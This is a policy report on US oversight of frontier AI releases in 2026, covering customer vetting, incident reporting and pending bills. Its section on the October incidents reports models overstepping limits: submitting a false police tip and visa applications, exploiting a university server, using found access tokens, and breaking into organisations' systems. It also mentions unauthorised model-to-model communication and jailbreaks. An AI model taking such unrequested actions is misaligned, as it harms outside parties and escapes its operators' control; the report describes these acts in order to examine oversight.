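OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, a month after officials finished the framework. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) described a gradual launch, and *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* (Compton, 2026) reported that enterprise users would get the model first. That group sounds far larger than the 20 or so organisations that previewed GPT-5.6.

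A staged launch could reflect a government review, but companies also stage launches for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of computing power. Officials were still sending developers the names of cleared partners two weeks after Astra's launch. The models are not identified, so those messages could concern Astra, one of Anthropic's Mythos models or something still unreleased. The messages could also have continued after September 17, which may only be the date when officials stopped searching their files.

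Google was more open about the government's part when it released Gemini 4 Argon on September 30. It said it was voluntarily giving the US government early access, according to *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, an Agence France-Presse report in The Standard. Google at first gave the model only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, and planned to collect their feedback before making it widely available.

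Argon's release resembles the procedure in the June order, with some differences of uncertain importance. Under the order, the government would receive a model before the trusted partners do, but Google's statement does not make clear who got Argon first. The report also does not say who vetted the experts. Google could have chosen them itself and only informed officials, or sent a list to ONCD and waited for an answer.

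Officials' part in the GPT-5.6 preview ended when the model went on general sale. They have a more lasting role in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, where they help review applicants for the highest tier.

### The dispute over choosing customers

The security argument for involving officials is that they may know things about a customer that a developer cannot find out. An intelligence agency might know, for example, that a respectable engineering company works for a foreign army. Roytburg and Nolan say the limits on GPT-5.6 are meant to keep its capabilities from criminals and hostile states. Officials objected to SK Telecom on grounds that Anthropic could not have found with its ownership test, although they have never published their evidence.

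Officials can also give priority to defenders. If a new model finds flaws that attackers could use, the people who maintain widely used software or run essential services need time with it first. Another part of the June order tells CISA to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A developer might prefer to start with its largest customers, and few of these organisations would be among them. The names of the GPT-5.6 partners are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government's involvement helped such organisations.

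In its announcement, OpenAI complained that the process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders, as well as from developers, businesses and partners abroad. The arguments for and against limited access both have merit, and the balance depends mostly on how many organisations get access and how long the preview lasts. A 13-day preview for 20 organisations gives a few defenders a head start and does the rest little harm. If it lasted six months, many defenders would lack a tool that their attackers might by then have obtained elsewhere.

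Altman wrote that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". He added that officials were doing a good job overall in a very difficult situation. Testing can be separated from customer selection, since the government had tested models for years without helping to choose who used them. But officials would not have learned about SK Telecom from testing. If the government gave up any say over customers, it would have to trust developers' checks or ask for customers' names without a right to object.

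#### Favouritism and secrecy

Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that officials could use their influence to reward friends and punish critics. The group says the administration has a history of making companies compete for favourable treatment and has retaliated against AI companies that set limits on how their technology is used. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the obvious example. No published account shows that politics affected the choice of GPT-5.6's partners, but because the names and criteria are secret, outsiders would have trouble telling if it had.

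Selection can distort competition even if officials are scrupulous. Suppose two firms sell security testing to banks, and only one gets a powerful model two weeks early. That firm can find flaws its rival misses and win customers as a result. The other firm may never learn that officials considered it, let alone why they left it out. Ropes & Gray warned that the order could create a tiered system in which some companies get preferential access to the best models.

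Several critics say the result amounts to licensing. According to Roytburg and Nolan, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that the United States had been under an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach. A formal licensing system would normally at least have published criteria and some way to appeal.

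The government has a reasonable case for keeping customers' names secret, since companies supply them in confidence and attackers could use them. That case does not cover the rules for choosing customers, because officials could publish the criteria, the deadlines and the office responsible without naming anybody. The order requires secrecy only for the benchmarking process. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, called the framework "the rulebook" for protecting the public and objected that only technology companies could read it. Representative Lori Trahan argued that oversight of AI belongs with a civilian agency, whose work people can see and question, rather than with the national security agencies.

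#### Smaller developers

A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the briefing room when officials discussed the framework. Smaller developers and those that release open models worry that the largest companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. They also fear that customers will prefer closed models with apparent government approval. Some companies that work with open models do not know whether they could submit one for review.

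But exclusion also has advantages. A small company trying to catch up can release an open model without waiting for officials or sending them a customer list. Whether the company gains or loses overall depends on how buyers regard the review. A hospital might take it as a sign of quality, while a start-up might be glad to use a model that the government had no part in releasing.

### The senators' letter of August 3

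On the day the White House announced the framework was complete, Democratic senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly wrote to six senior officials (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). The recipients included Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. The senators supported action against misuse but called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable". They asked nine questions and wanted an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

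The senators asked what public process officials use to judge whether a model is risky enough to justify restrictions, including limits on customers' access. They asked which agencies and officials make those decisions, and under what legal authority. They also asked how the government would tell an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk, and whether it would treat developers with comparable models alike.

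The senators also asked about fairness to the companies, including whether a developer would get notice, a chance to submit technical evidence and a way to appeal. They asked what authority officials rely on when they informally tell a developer to change a model, particularly under threat of an export control, and how officials record such demands. The question about records is relevant to the June negotiations, much of which took place in calls and meetings.

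The senators also argued that unpredictable restrictions help China, because customers who fear losing an American model may choose a Chinese one that they can download and keep. As evidence, they noted in the letter that shares in a Chinese AI company roughly doubled after the June 12 order, but that reflects investors' expectations rather than customers' decisions. They also mentioned a company that had to use a Chinese model to investigate a breach by OpenAI's models in July, because American models refused to help. Those refusals are mainly a problem with safeguards, though the senators suggested that developers were making them too strict out of fear of the government.

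In a later court case, the government identified one record on the legal authority the senators had asked about, a draft executive order from May 24 that includes discussion between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. It withheld all seven pages, citing exemptions for presidential communications, internal deliberations and legal advice. The senators wanted Congress to settle the question of authority by passing a law with clear public standards.

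### Why a voluntary review may seem compulsory

A developer can decline the review without breaking any rule in the June order, but it has to consider what else the government could do. On June 12, Commerce showed that it could force a company to withdraw its main product within hours by sending a letter that cited little evidence. Twelve days later, Lutnick, who had signed that letter, was discussing GPT-5.6 with Altman. None of the reports says that Lutnick threatened OpenAI with export controls, but Altman would already have known about the power. In July, the head of BIS explicitly linked the review to export controls in his testimony to Congress.

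Cooperating with government review is also likely to disrupt a company's business less. OpenAI accepted a 13-day preview with a few customers and then launched as planned, whereas Anthropic lost Fable 5 for 18 days after customers had already built products on it. OpenAI called the limited preview "the strongest path to broader availability", which may mean it saw the preview as the less disruptive of two delays.

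Anthropic has even less freedom to refuse, because access before release was one of the promises it made when the June restrictions ended. The review is voluntary in that Anthropic agreed to it, but withdrawing could bring back the licence requirement.

A request is also hard to challenge in court. When Legion LegalTech sued over Fable 5, it could point to a formal letter. A customer left out of the GPT-5.6 preview could have pointed only to a private understanding between OpenAI and the White House, and OpenAI could have said that it was free to choose its own customers.

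Pressure to take part can also come from outside government. Ropes & Gray expects that if most developers join the review, it may become an informal standard of care, and a company that stays out may damage its reputation. After a serious cyberattack, its customers and perhaps a court would want to know why it skipped a test its competitors took.

However, cooperating with the government does not guarantee that a developer will avoid restrictions. Commerce restricted Fable 5 three days after its launch, although the government had helped test it and, according to people close to Anthropic, had not objected to its release. A developer is more likely to respond by seeking written approval from more offices than by concluding that informal approval is worth little.

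Developers still have some choice, and they can benefit from the review. Government testers may know about attack methods that companies have not seen. The three largest developers also had a chance to influence the framework before it was final. The pressure is weakest on companies that do not expect Commerce to act against them. The framework leaves out open models, so their developers have little reason to send ONCD a list of first customers, and after release they would not know who most of their users were.

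## Reporting unauthorised access and other incidents

In a pre-release review, officials can learn who is supposed to have access to a model. They learn about other users only if someone notices and reports them. The report may name a company, or it may describe only an account opened under a false name or a pattern of suspicious requests with no name attached.

"Unauthorised access" can also mean that a model got into somebody else's computer system. Most of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in the summer and autumn of 2026 were of this kind, and happened while the company was running the models itself. No outsider had gained access to a model, but these incidents led the administration to demand immediate reports from every AI company.

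### The April investigation

On April 21, Bloomberg reported that a few members of a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since April 7, the day Anthropic announced it. One member reportedly had access to Anthropic's systems through work for a contractor, and the group guessed the model's online address from how Anthropic had named earlier ones. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment and had found no sign that its own systems were affected.

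A list of approved organisations would not have revealed these users. If Bloomberg's account is right, they gained access through a company with a legitimate connection to Anthropic, and only records of individual logins could have shown that the wrong people were using that connection. Anthropic's wording suggests that it learned of the problem from the press, two weeks after the access began. The April reports don't establish whether the government heard any earlier.

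### Distillation through false accounts

Distillation requires many answers, and a single customer asking for all of them would stand out. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of spreading their requests across about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which together had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, about as many as a busy programmer might have.

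Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers reportedly used services that resell access. One such service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic. Anthropic said it traced the campaigns to the three companies through IP addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure, in some cases with help from other firms. It could therefore name the companies only after an investigation, and a list of account holders would have been almost useless to officials. Outsiders can't check the attribution without the underlying records.

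Anthropic said it was sharing technical evidence with "relevant authorities" but gave no date. On February 12, OpenAI sent a memo to the House committee on competition with China, accusing DeepSeek of continuing to distil American models and describing accounts linked to DeepSeek employees that disguised where their requests came from. News reports on the memo did not include a count of accounts like the one Anthropic gave.

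Developers also publish periodic reports on misuse. In September, Anthropic (2026) published a threat intelligence report covering cases from December 2025 to August 2026, so some were about nine months old when the public read about them. The report calls attackers "Generative Threat Groups" and gives them internal labels, which help analysts follow a group across cases but don't reveal who its members are. Officials should now hear about cases sooner, because Anthropic promised in June to show them these reports before publication.

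### Three claims about Chinese access to Mythos

In June, unnamed sources made three different claims about China and Anthropic's models, and later reports often merged them.

Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited one person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) identified the model as Mythos 5. That model was online for only about three days before the shutdown, so any group that accessed it had little time to use it.

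Another claim concerns SK Telecom, a customer to which Anthropic had given access. Semafor reported the remaining claim, that a China-linked group was suspected of using the jailbreak Amazon had found. Such a group would not have needed to break in or join an access list, because Fable 5 was on general sale.

| Claim | Public evidence | Records that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| A China-linked group got into Mythos | None beyond the unnamed source; no name, date or method | Login records at Anthropic, its vendors and its partners |
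| A customer on the access list had ties to China | SK Telecom's past and present investments in China; nothing that shows misuse | The access list, company registers, intelligence files |
| A China-linked group used the jailbreak | None beyond the report of a suspicion | Prompts and answers, normally deleted after 30 days |

The claims may overlap. An official who considered SK Telecom "China-linked" could have told a reporter that a China-linked group had access, in which case there was no intruder. But officials may also have had intelligence about a separate break-in. If the White House never raised Chinese access with Anthropic, as the company's spokesperson said, officials probably didn't give the company enough detail to search its records. Most prompts from the three days before the shutdown were due for deletion by July 12.

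### The October incidents

In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unrequested actions on real websites. The best-documented case is a false murder tip. On the night of July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was generating and carrying out practice tasks on randomly chosen webpages, one of which was a Philadelphia police form for information about unsolved murders. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description in the area", left the contact fields blank and sent the form. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid sending forms.

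A model also submitted 20 non-immigrant visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. A department official gave these figures in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) and said that the department had processed none of the applications and that nobody had hacked its systems. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* adds that all 20 were incomplete.

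Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) probably describes the same events, though it doesn't mention visas because the company agreed not to name the organisations involved. According to the summary in Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*, a test required an unreleased research model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to open or the model closed it by accident, the model went to the real government site and submitted the form there. It did this several times in the same test.

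Other cases came closer to hacking. When an analysis tool on a university's public website returned an error, Mythos Preview found a flaw in another script on the site and used it to run its calculation on the university's server, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*. Mythos 5, asked to work out where a photograph was taken, found access tokens in the settings file of a local government's map site and used them to download data directly.

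| Date (2026) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May | A model submits one visa application. | State Department official |
| July | Anthropic begins reviewing records of its models' tests. | ITmedia |
| July 18 | Haiku 4.5 sends the false tip. | Philadelphia police |
| August | A model submits 19 more visa applications. | State Department official |
| September 28 | Anthropic discovers the false tip. | Philadelphia police |
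| October 7 | Anthropic notifies the police. ITmedia gives October 8, after technical checks. | Philadelphia police |
| October 8 | Anthropic notifies the State Department. | State Department official |
| October 9 | Anthropic contacts the Super Intelligence Force and publishes its report. | Super Intelligence Force; Anthropic |

#### Where the time went

Anthropic notified the police 81 days after the false tip, and didn't know about the tip for the first 72 of those days. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that when Anthropic notified the police, it also told them about its planned publication, which was two days away. The May visa application took longer to reach the State Department, between 130 and 160 days depending on the date in May.

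Detection was slow partly because Anthropic had been looking for something worse. Its review began with cybersecurity tests. The prompts in those tests described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access, but Anthropic had left the connection open because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner. On July 30 the company disclosed that Claude had broken into three real organisations' systems during such tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found these cases in a scan of about 141,000 records but missed a fourth, from January. Anthropic came across the fourth case in August while gathering records for METR, an outside evaluation group.

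Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for review by Claude, and on September 9 the company reported that it had found no other cases as severe as the four. The false tip turned up 19 days later. Anthropic regards the October cases as much less serious, so this discovery is consistent with the earlier report, but it shows how much the results depend on what a search is designed to find.

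The organisations that received the submissions didn't identify the cause either. The police website marked the tip as spam and never passed it to detectives, and the State Department left the incomplete applications unprocessed. Both had protected themselves from the false information but had no reason to investigate its source. Only Anthropic had records showing which model had visited which page.

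A company can also notice an incident and fail to act on it. After the July disclosure, members of Congress wrote to Anthropic that its models had hacked companies without Anthropic's knowledge (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar asked for Anthropic's internal rules on when staff must tell its leaders, the affected parties and the government about an incident. It also cited OpenAI's admission that one of its teams had seen models communicating without authorisation in late May, but nobody had escalated the finding. Mint cites an AI expert who told Reuters that leading companies had probably had other incidents they had not detected or disclosed.

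Anthropic told the police about the tip nine days after learning of it. It may have needed some of that time to confirm what had happened, which would fit ITmedia's reference to technical checks. An unconfirmed warning can do damage, as Anthropic learned in June when officials acted on Amazon's finding within a day. But a short notice to the police on September 28 would have carried little risk, and it would have let them look up the tip and make sure no detective was relying on it.

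Anthropic says the cases had "minimal real-world impact". *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal tests.

### The Super Intelligence Force's demand

The Super Intelligence Force is a new White House body that oversees AI. Its name follows President Trump's September 29 order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and the administration's AI czar, spoke for it in the October dispute. Its co-chairs include the head of the Federal Trade Commission and a Pentagon undersecretary.

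On October 9, hours after hearing from Anthropic, the Force said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. It said the process was "not optional" and that it would not tolerate delayed notification. It told Anthropic to be open with the affected organisations and the public, and to offer help to anyone harmed. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called the demand a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

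The statement filled a gap in the government's plans. A month earlier, Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) had reported that the secret framework for reviewing new models had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by models they had not yet released. If Anthropic's report describes the visa applications, an unreleased model made them.

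The statement leaves a company unsure how to comply. It doesn't define an "incident", so a company can't tell whether to report any model that sends an unwanted form or only a model that does real harm. It doesn't specify whether "immediately" means after the event, after its discovery or after an investigation ends. The Force didn't name an office to receive reports. Anthropic told the police, the State Department and the Force on three different days, and told the Force last, if the dates each gave are right.

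The Force also did not name a penalty or cite a law. It referred to a "memorandum of understanding" with the leading developers, apparently the accord they had signed ten days earlier, but reports of the accord's text include no duty to report incidents. The administration has other ways to press companies. Commerce could restrict Anthropic's models again if the company broke its June promise to report malicious activity. But a model filling in the wrong form by mistake would hardly count as malicious activity, and any promises other developers made are not public.

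### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, the day after Anthropic discovered the false tip. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The one-page text commits each of them to four measures:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use
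- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the auditors' reports.

IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes much of the accord, under which controls should ensure that models do not hack or "gain access to technical systems in unintended ways". That wording describes several of the October cases well. The accord also allows that turning the measures into law may eventually "make sense". President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* reports that it sets no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply.

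None of the provisions quoted in these reports requires a company to disclose its customers or to tell the government about an incident. Under the accord, auditors report problems to the company's own board. An auditor who discovered that a developer had lost track of who was using a restricted model would report that to the board committee, and officials would hear about it only if the company chose to tell them.

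The December follow-up did not change this. According to Reuters, the White House announced on December 3 that the six companies would set up their safety teams and hire auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by January 31, 2027. The standards could still require companies to keep better records of their users or to report incidents to the government.

### Reporting deadlines in law

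California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, both require developers of frontier models to report certain incidents to the state. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines in days for these reports.

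| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Does unauthorised access count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services | Only access to model weights that results in death or injury |
| SB 53, urgent cases | Such an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police | As above |
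| RAISE Act, as amended | A "critical safety incident", defined much as in California | 72 hours | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | As in California |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after learning of the model's involvement | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | If it causes the disruption |
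| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same | Yes, including theft of model weights |
| EU code | A death | 10 days | Same | If it causes the death |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Same | If it causes the harm |

The American definitions are narrow. California's definition of a critical safety incident also includes harm from a "catastrophic risk", broadly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that significantly increases catastrophic risk.

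Under these definitions, neither the reported use of Mythos Preview by forum members in April nor the distillation through 24,000 false accounts would have triggered a report, because neither involved access to the weights or harm to anyone. Under the EU code, a company would have to decide whether such access was a serious cybersecurity breach. Unauthorised use of a restricted hacking model seems more likely to qualify than accounts that broke a public model's terms of service.

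The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further. Its reportable incidents included "unauthorized use of a frontier model" and a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the incident showed an increased risk of critical harm. The later amendments replaced that list with a definition close to California's. This gave developers similar rules in both states but removed the clause that came closest to requiring a report about who was using a model.

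#### The October case under each deadline

Anthropic discovered the false tip on September 28 and gave its notices between October 7 and October 9. If every deadline had applied to the tip and had run from the date of discovery, Anthropic would have given its notices 9 to 11 days after the deadlines began to run.

| Rule | Due date | Notice in time? | Did the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, 15 days | October 13 | Yes | Probably not; no injury or catastrophic risk |
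| SB 53, 24 hours | September 29 | No | No; nobody was in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act, 72 hours | October 1 | No | No; not yet in force, and the definition is similar |
| EU code, 2 days | September 30 | No | No; no disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU code, 5 days | October 3 | No | Probably not; the model used a public form |
| EU code, 10 days | October 8 | Only the earlier notices | No; nobody died |
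| EU code, 15 days | October 13 | Yes | Probably not; no serious harm |
| Super Intelligence Force, "immediately" | No fixed date | Not on a strict reading | Announced only on October 9 |

Anthropic would also have had to tell the right office, since a notice to the Philadelphia police would not have satisfied rules that require a report to authorities in Sacramento, New York or Brussels. Anthropic's discovery of the visa application incidents is harder to date, because the Force said only that it happened in late September. If the company found them on September 21, even a 15-day deadline would have expired on October 6, two days before it told the State Department.

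The incidents Anthropic disclosed in July would have been a better test of the EU code. Claude had broken into real organisations' systems, which fits the description of a cybersecurity breach much better than a form sent by mistake, though Anthropic would still have had to judge whether the breaches were serious. The use of the university's server falls between the break-ins and the form.

Under all three legal regimes, the reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident or learns of its model's part in it. This is reasonable, since developers can't report what they don't know. But a 72-hour deadline would have shortened the Philadelphia police's 81-day wait for notice by only six days, unless Anthropic had also searched its records sooner.

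## Proposals for a standing notification system

Under a standing notification system, companies would routinely tell a named government recipient who has access to a restricted model, in notices with fixed contents and deadlines. Incident reports, by contrast, reach officials only after something has gone wrong. The main proposals each include part of a standing notification system. Researchers have designed customer checks for companies that rent out computing power, and members of Congress have written bills about developers and their incidents, but these proposals contain little about the customers of a finished model.

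### Customer checks for computing providers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) sets out a full scheme for bank-style customer checks on AI computing, an idea Microsoft had already suggested. Cloud providers would check only customers that use enough computing power to train a frontier model. The threshold would start at about the level needed for GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they could work out how much computing power a customer had used without looking at its code or data. They would set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off a customer that reached it without completing the checks.

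The provider would collect the customer's registration details, the names of its directors and owners, and a general description of how it planned to use the computing power. The provider would report a customer to the government only if the customer matched a "high-risk" profile. Possible signs of high risk include being on the Entity List, unclear funding, strong ties to a country of concern, or a request for far more computing power than leading models normally need. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme.

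A rule about "ties" might have covered SK Telecom, which Anthropic's ownership test did not. But someone would still have had to decide whether a holding company in Beijing counted as a significant tie.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed a larger role for cloud providers. It compared them with airlines, which by law keep passenger records, verify identities and refuse boarding to some people. Cloud providers would keep records of large computing jobs, verify what customers say about those jobs, cut off customers who break the rules and help protect model weights from theft. The 2024 proposed rule on cloud providers asked for detailed information only about foreign customers. Heim and colleagues wanted to add Americans who train frontier models, because dangerous models can also come from American developers.

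Both papers leave out the customers at issue in the Mythos dispute. Egan and Heim don't cover the computing power used to run a finished model, and Heim and colleagues exclude services that sell access to ready-made models, though they note that their methods could help governments regulate those services too. The identity checks would be easy to apply to these customers, but the computing threshold, like the one in the November chip rule, would not.

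### Remote access and graded access

A law on remote access could reach those customers. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that the House version of the bill appears to cover finished software used online, and so would in effect let BIS control access to American AI models. The Senate version covers only rented infrastructure, and IAPS wants to add managed services on which customers "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" a model. The word "operate" could arguably bring in Amazon Bedrock. If Congress includes finished models, IAPS wants it to spell out what BIS can and can't control. The bill would let BIS require licenses, so officials would get names only from companies that had to apply for one.

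A graded system would require more information for access to more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes for cyber defenders already work this way. The libertarian Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* makes a similar distinction. It opposes broad customer checks but accepts them when a developer gives a small group of partners early access to its most capable systems. Such checks would have covered the Glasswing partners but not the hundreds of millions of people who could use Fable 5. However, a rule requiring developers to know who their partners are wouldn't necessarily require them to tell the government.

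### The bills in Congress

The most detailed bill is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large developers would have to register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and name their main owners, but not their customers. A privately held developer would have to name every owner with a stake of at least 5%, while a publicly traded one would name only those with at least 50%. Anthropic, which has been publicly traded since November, would not have to name Amazon or Google.

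Developers would report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had happened. The definition is broader than California's because it includes unauthorised access to model weights even if nobody was hurt. The forum members' reported use of Mythos Preview in April probably would not count under either definition.

The bill would also give officials some notice of limited releases. Developers would normally have to publish a report on a new model by the time they released it. If a release was confidential for security reasons, they could delay publication but would still have to send the report to the Under Secretary by the time of release. The report would cover the model's intended uses, restrictions and risks. The current text doesn't require a list of the first customers, but Congress could easily add that requirement.

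The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", with the same thresholds for casualties and damage as California's law. The Secretary could limit the order to particular people or means of access, and so make a developer remove one customer without shutting down the model for everyone. The developer would have these protections:

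- notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time
- a statement of the conditions for lifting the order
- a hearing, if it applies within ten days, with a decision within 30 days of the application
- the end of a provisional order after 45 days at most, unless the Secretary issues a final order, which the developer can challenge in court.

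Five senators had asked the administration about most of these points in August (Office of Senator Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). The protections might still have come too late for Anthropic in June, because the restrictions lasted only 18 days. Only developers can apply for the hearing, so a customer that lost access under such an order could not.

According to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), no federal official could restrict a frontier model for this kind of risk in any other way. But a future administration could use export law again by citing foreign military intelligence, as the June 12 letter did, and arguing that this was a different reason.

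The computing threshold may also become outdated. Egan and Heim expected that developers would need less computing power over time to get the same results, so they wanted regulators to be able to lower the threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could only raise it.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would report major safety incidents to Commerce, and outside evaluators would report any imminent risk within 72 hours. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model. That would protect developers better than a hearing held after a halt order, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a rule after June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the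 draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

| Proposal | Models or customers covered | What officials receive | When | Recipient | Confidentiality | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim | Customers with enough computing power to train a frontier model | High-risk cases; providers keep names, owners and purposes | Checks before the threshold; no fixed deadline for reports | New Commerce unit | Providers don't examine code or data | None described |
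| House remote-access bill | Items under US export law, used over a network | Licence applications | Before access | BIS | Existing export law | Existing export law |
| FRONTIER Act | Models above 10^26 operations | Incidents and developers' owners; no customer names | Incidents within 72 hours | Commerce; states that opt in | Commerce staff who need to know | Hearing, then court |
| Anthropic's draft | Very large models from the largest developers | Major incidents and imminent risks | Imminent risks within 72 hours | Commerce | Not public | A judge decides on any suspension |
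| Current voluntary review | Covered frontier models | Names of proposed partners | Before access | Office of the National Cyber Director | Secret | None known |

Officials routinely get the names of a finished model's first customers only through the voluntary review, which has no published rules. The FRONTIER Act includes published rules and an appeal, but no requirement to report those names.

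Other bills would give information or powers to different agencies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require developers of designated models to report to the Commerce Secretary. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Homeland Security Department emergency powers, according to the Office of Representative Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a Senate bill on catastrophic risks.

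None of the federal proposals had become law by late November (Tam, *United States*). In September, Obernolte still hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a possible floor vote on a combined bill in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that don't pass by early January will lapse. Democrats will then take control of both chambers, but it is unclear what kind of AI legislation they would pursue (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

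### How well bank reporting works

American banks send two main kinds of report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. According to GAO, they generally file a currency transaction report whenever a customer deposits more than $10,000 in cash, and a suspicious-activity report when they identify a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more. Banks file the cash report automatically but must judge whether a transaction is suspicious.

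A bank normally has 30 days after detecting suspicious activity to report it, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect, and it must not tell the customer about the report. FinCEN received about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 financial year. Filing a report doesn't stop the transaction, and BuzzFeed News reported that banks could keep processing and profiting from transactions they had flagged.

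The best evidence of waste concerns cash reports. GAO found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to access only about 5.4% of those filed from 2014 to 2023. The evidence for suspicious-activity reports is weaker. Sources told BuzzFeed News that most are never read, but that isn't a measurement. An unread report can also become useful years later, when an investigator searches for a name.

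The Cato Institute points out that in one year bank reporting cost $59 billion and produced 28 million reports but only 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service, the tax agency. That comparison makes the system look worse than it is, because other agencies use the reports too. According to Vixio's *US Agencies Report Continued Satisfaction With FinCEN Data Tools*, the FBI said that almost 15% of its active investigations in the 2023 financial year were linked to suspicious-activity or cash reports, but a link doesn't show that a report started the case or helped to solve it. GAO has recommended that the Justice Department work with other agencies on a way to collect government-wide data on investigation outcomes.

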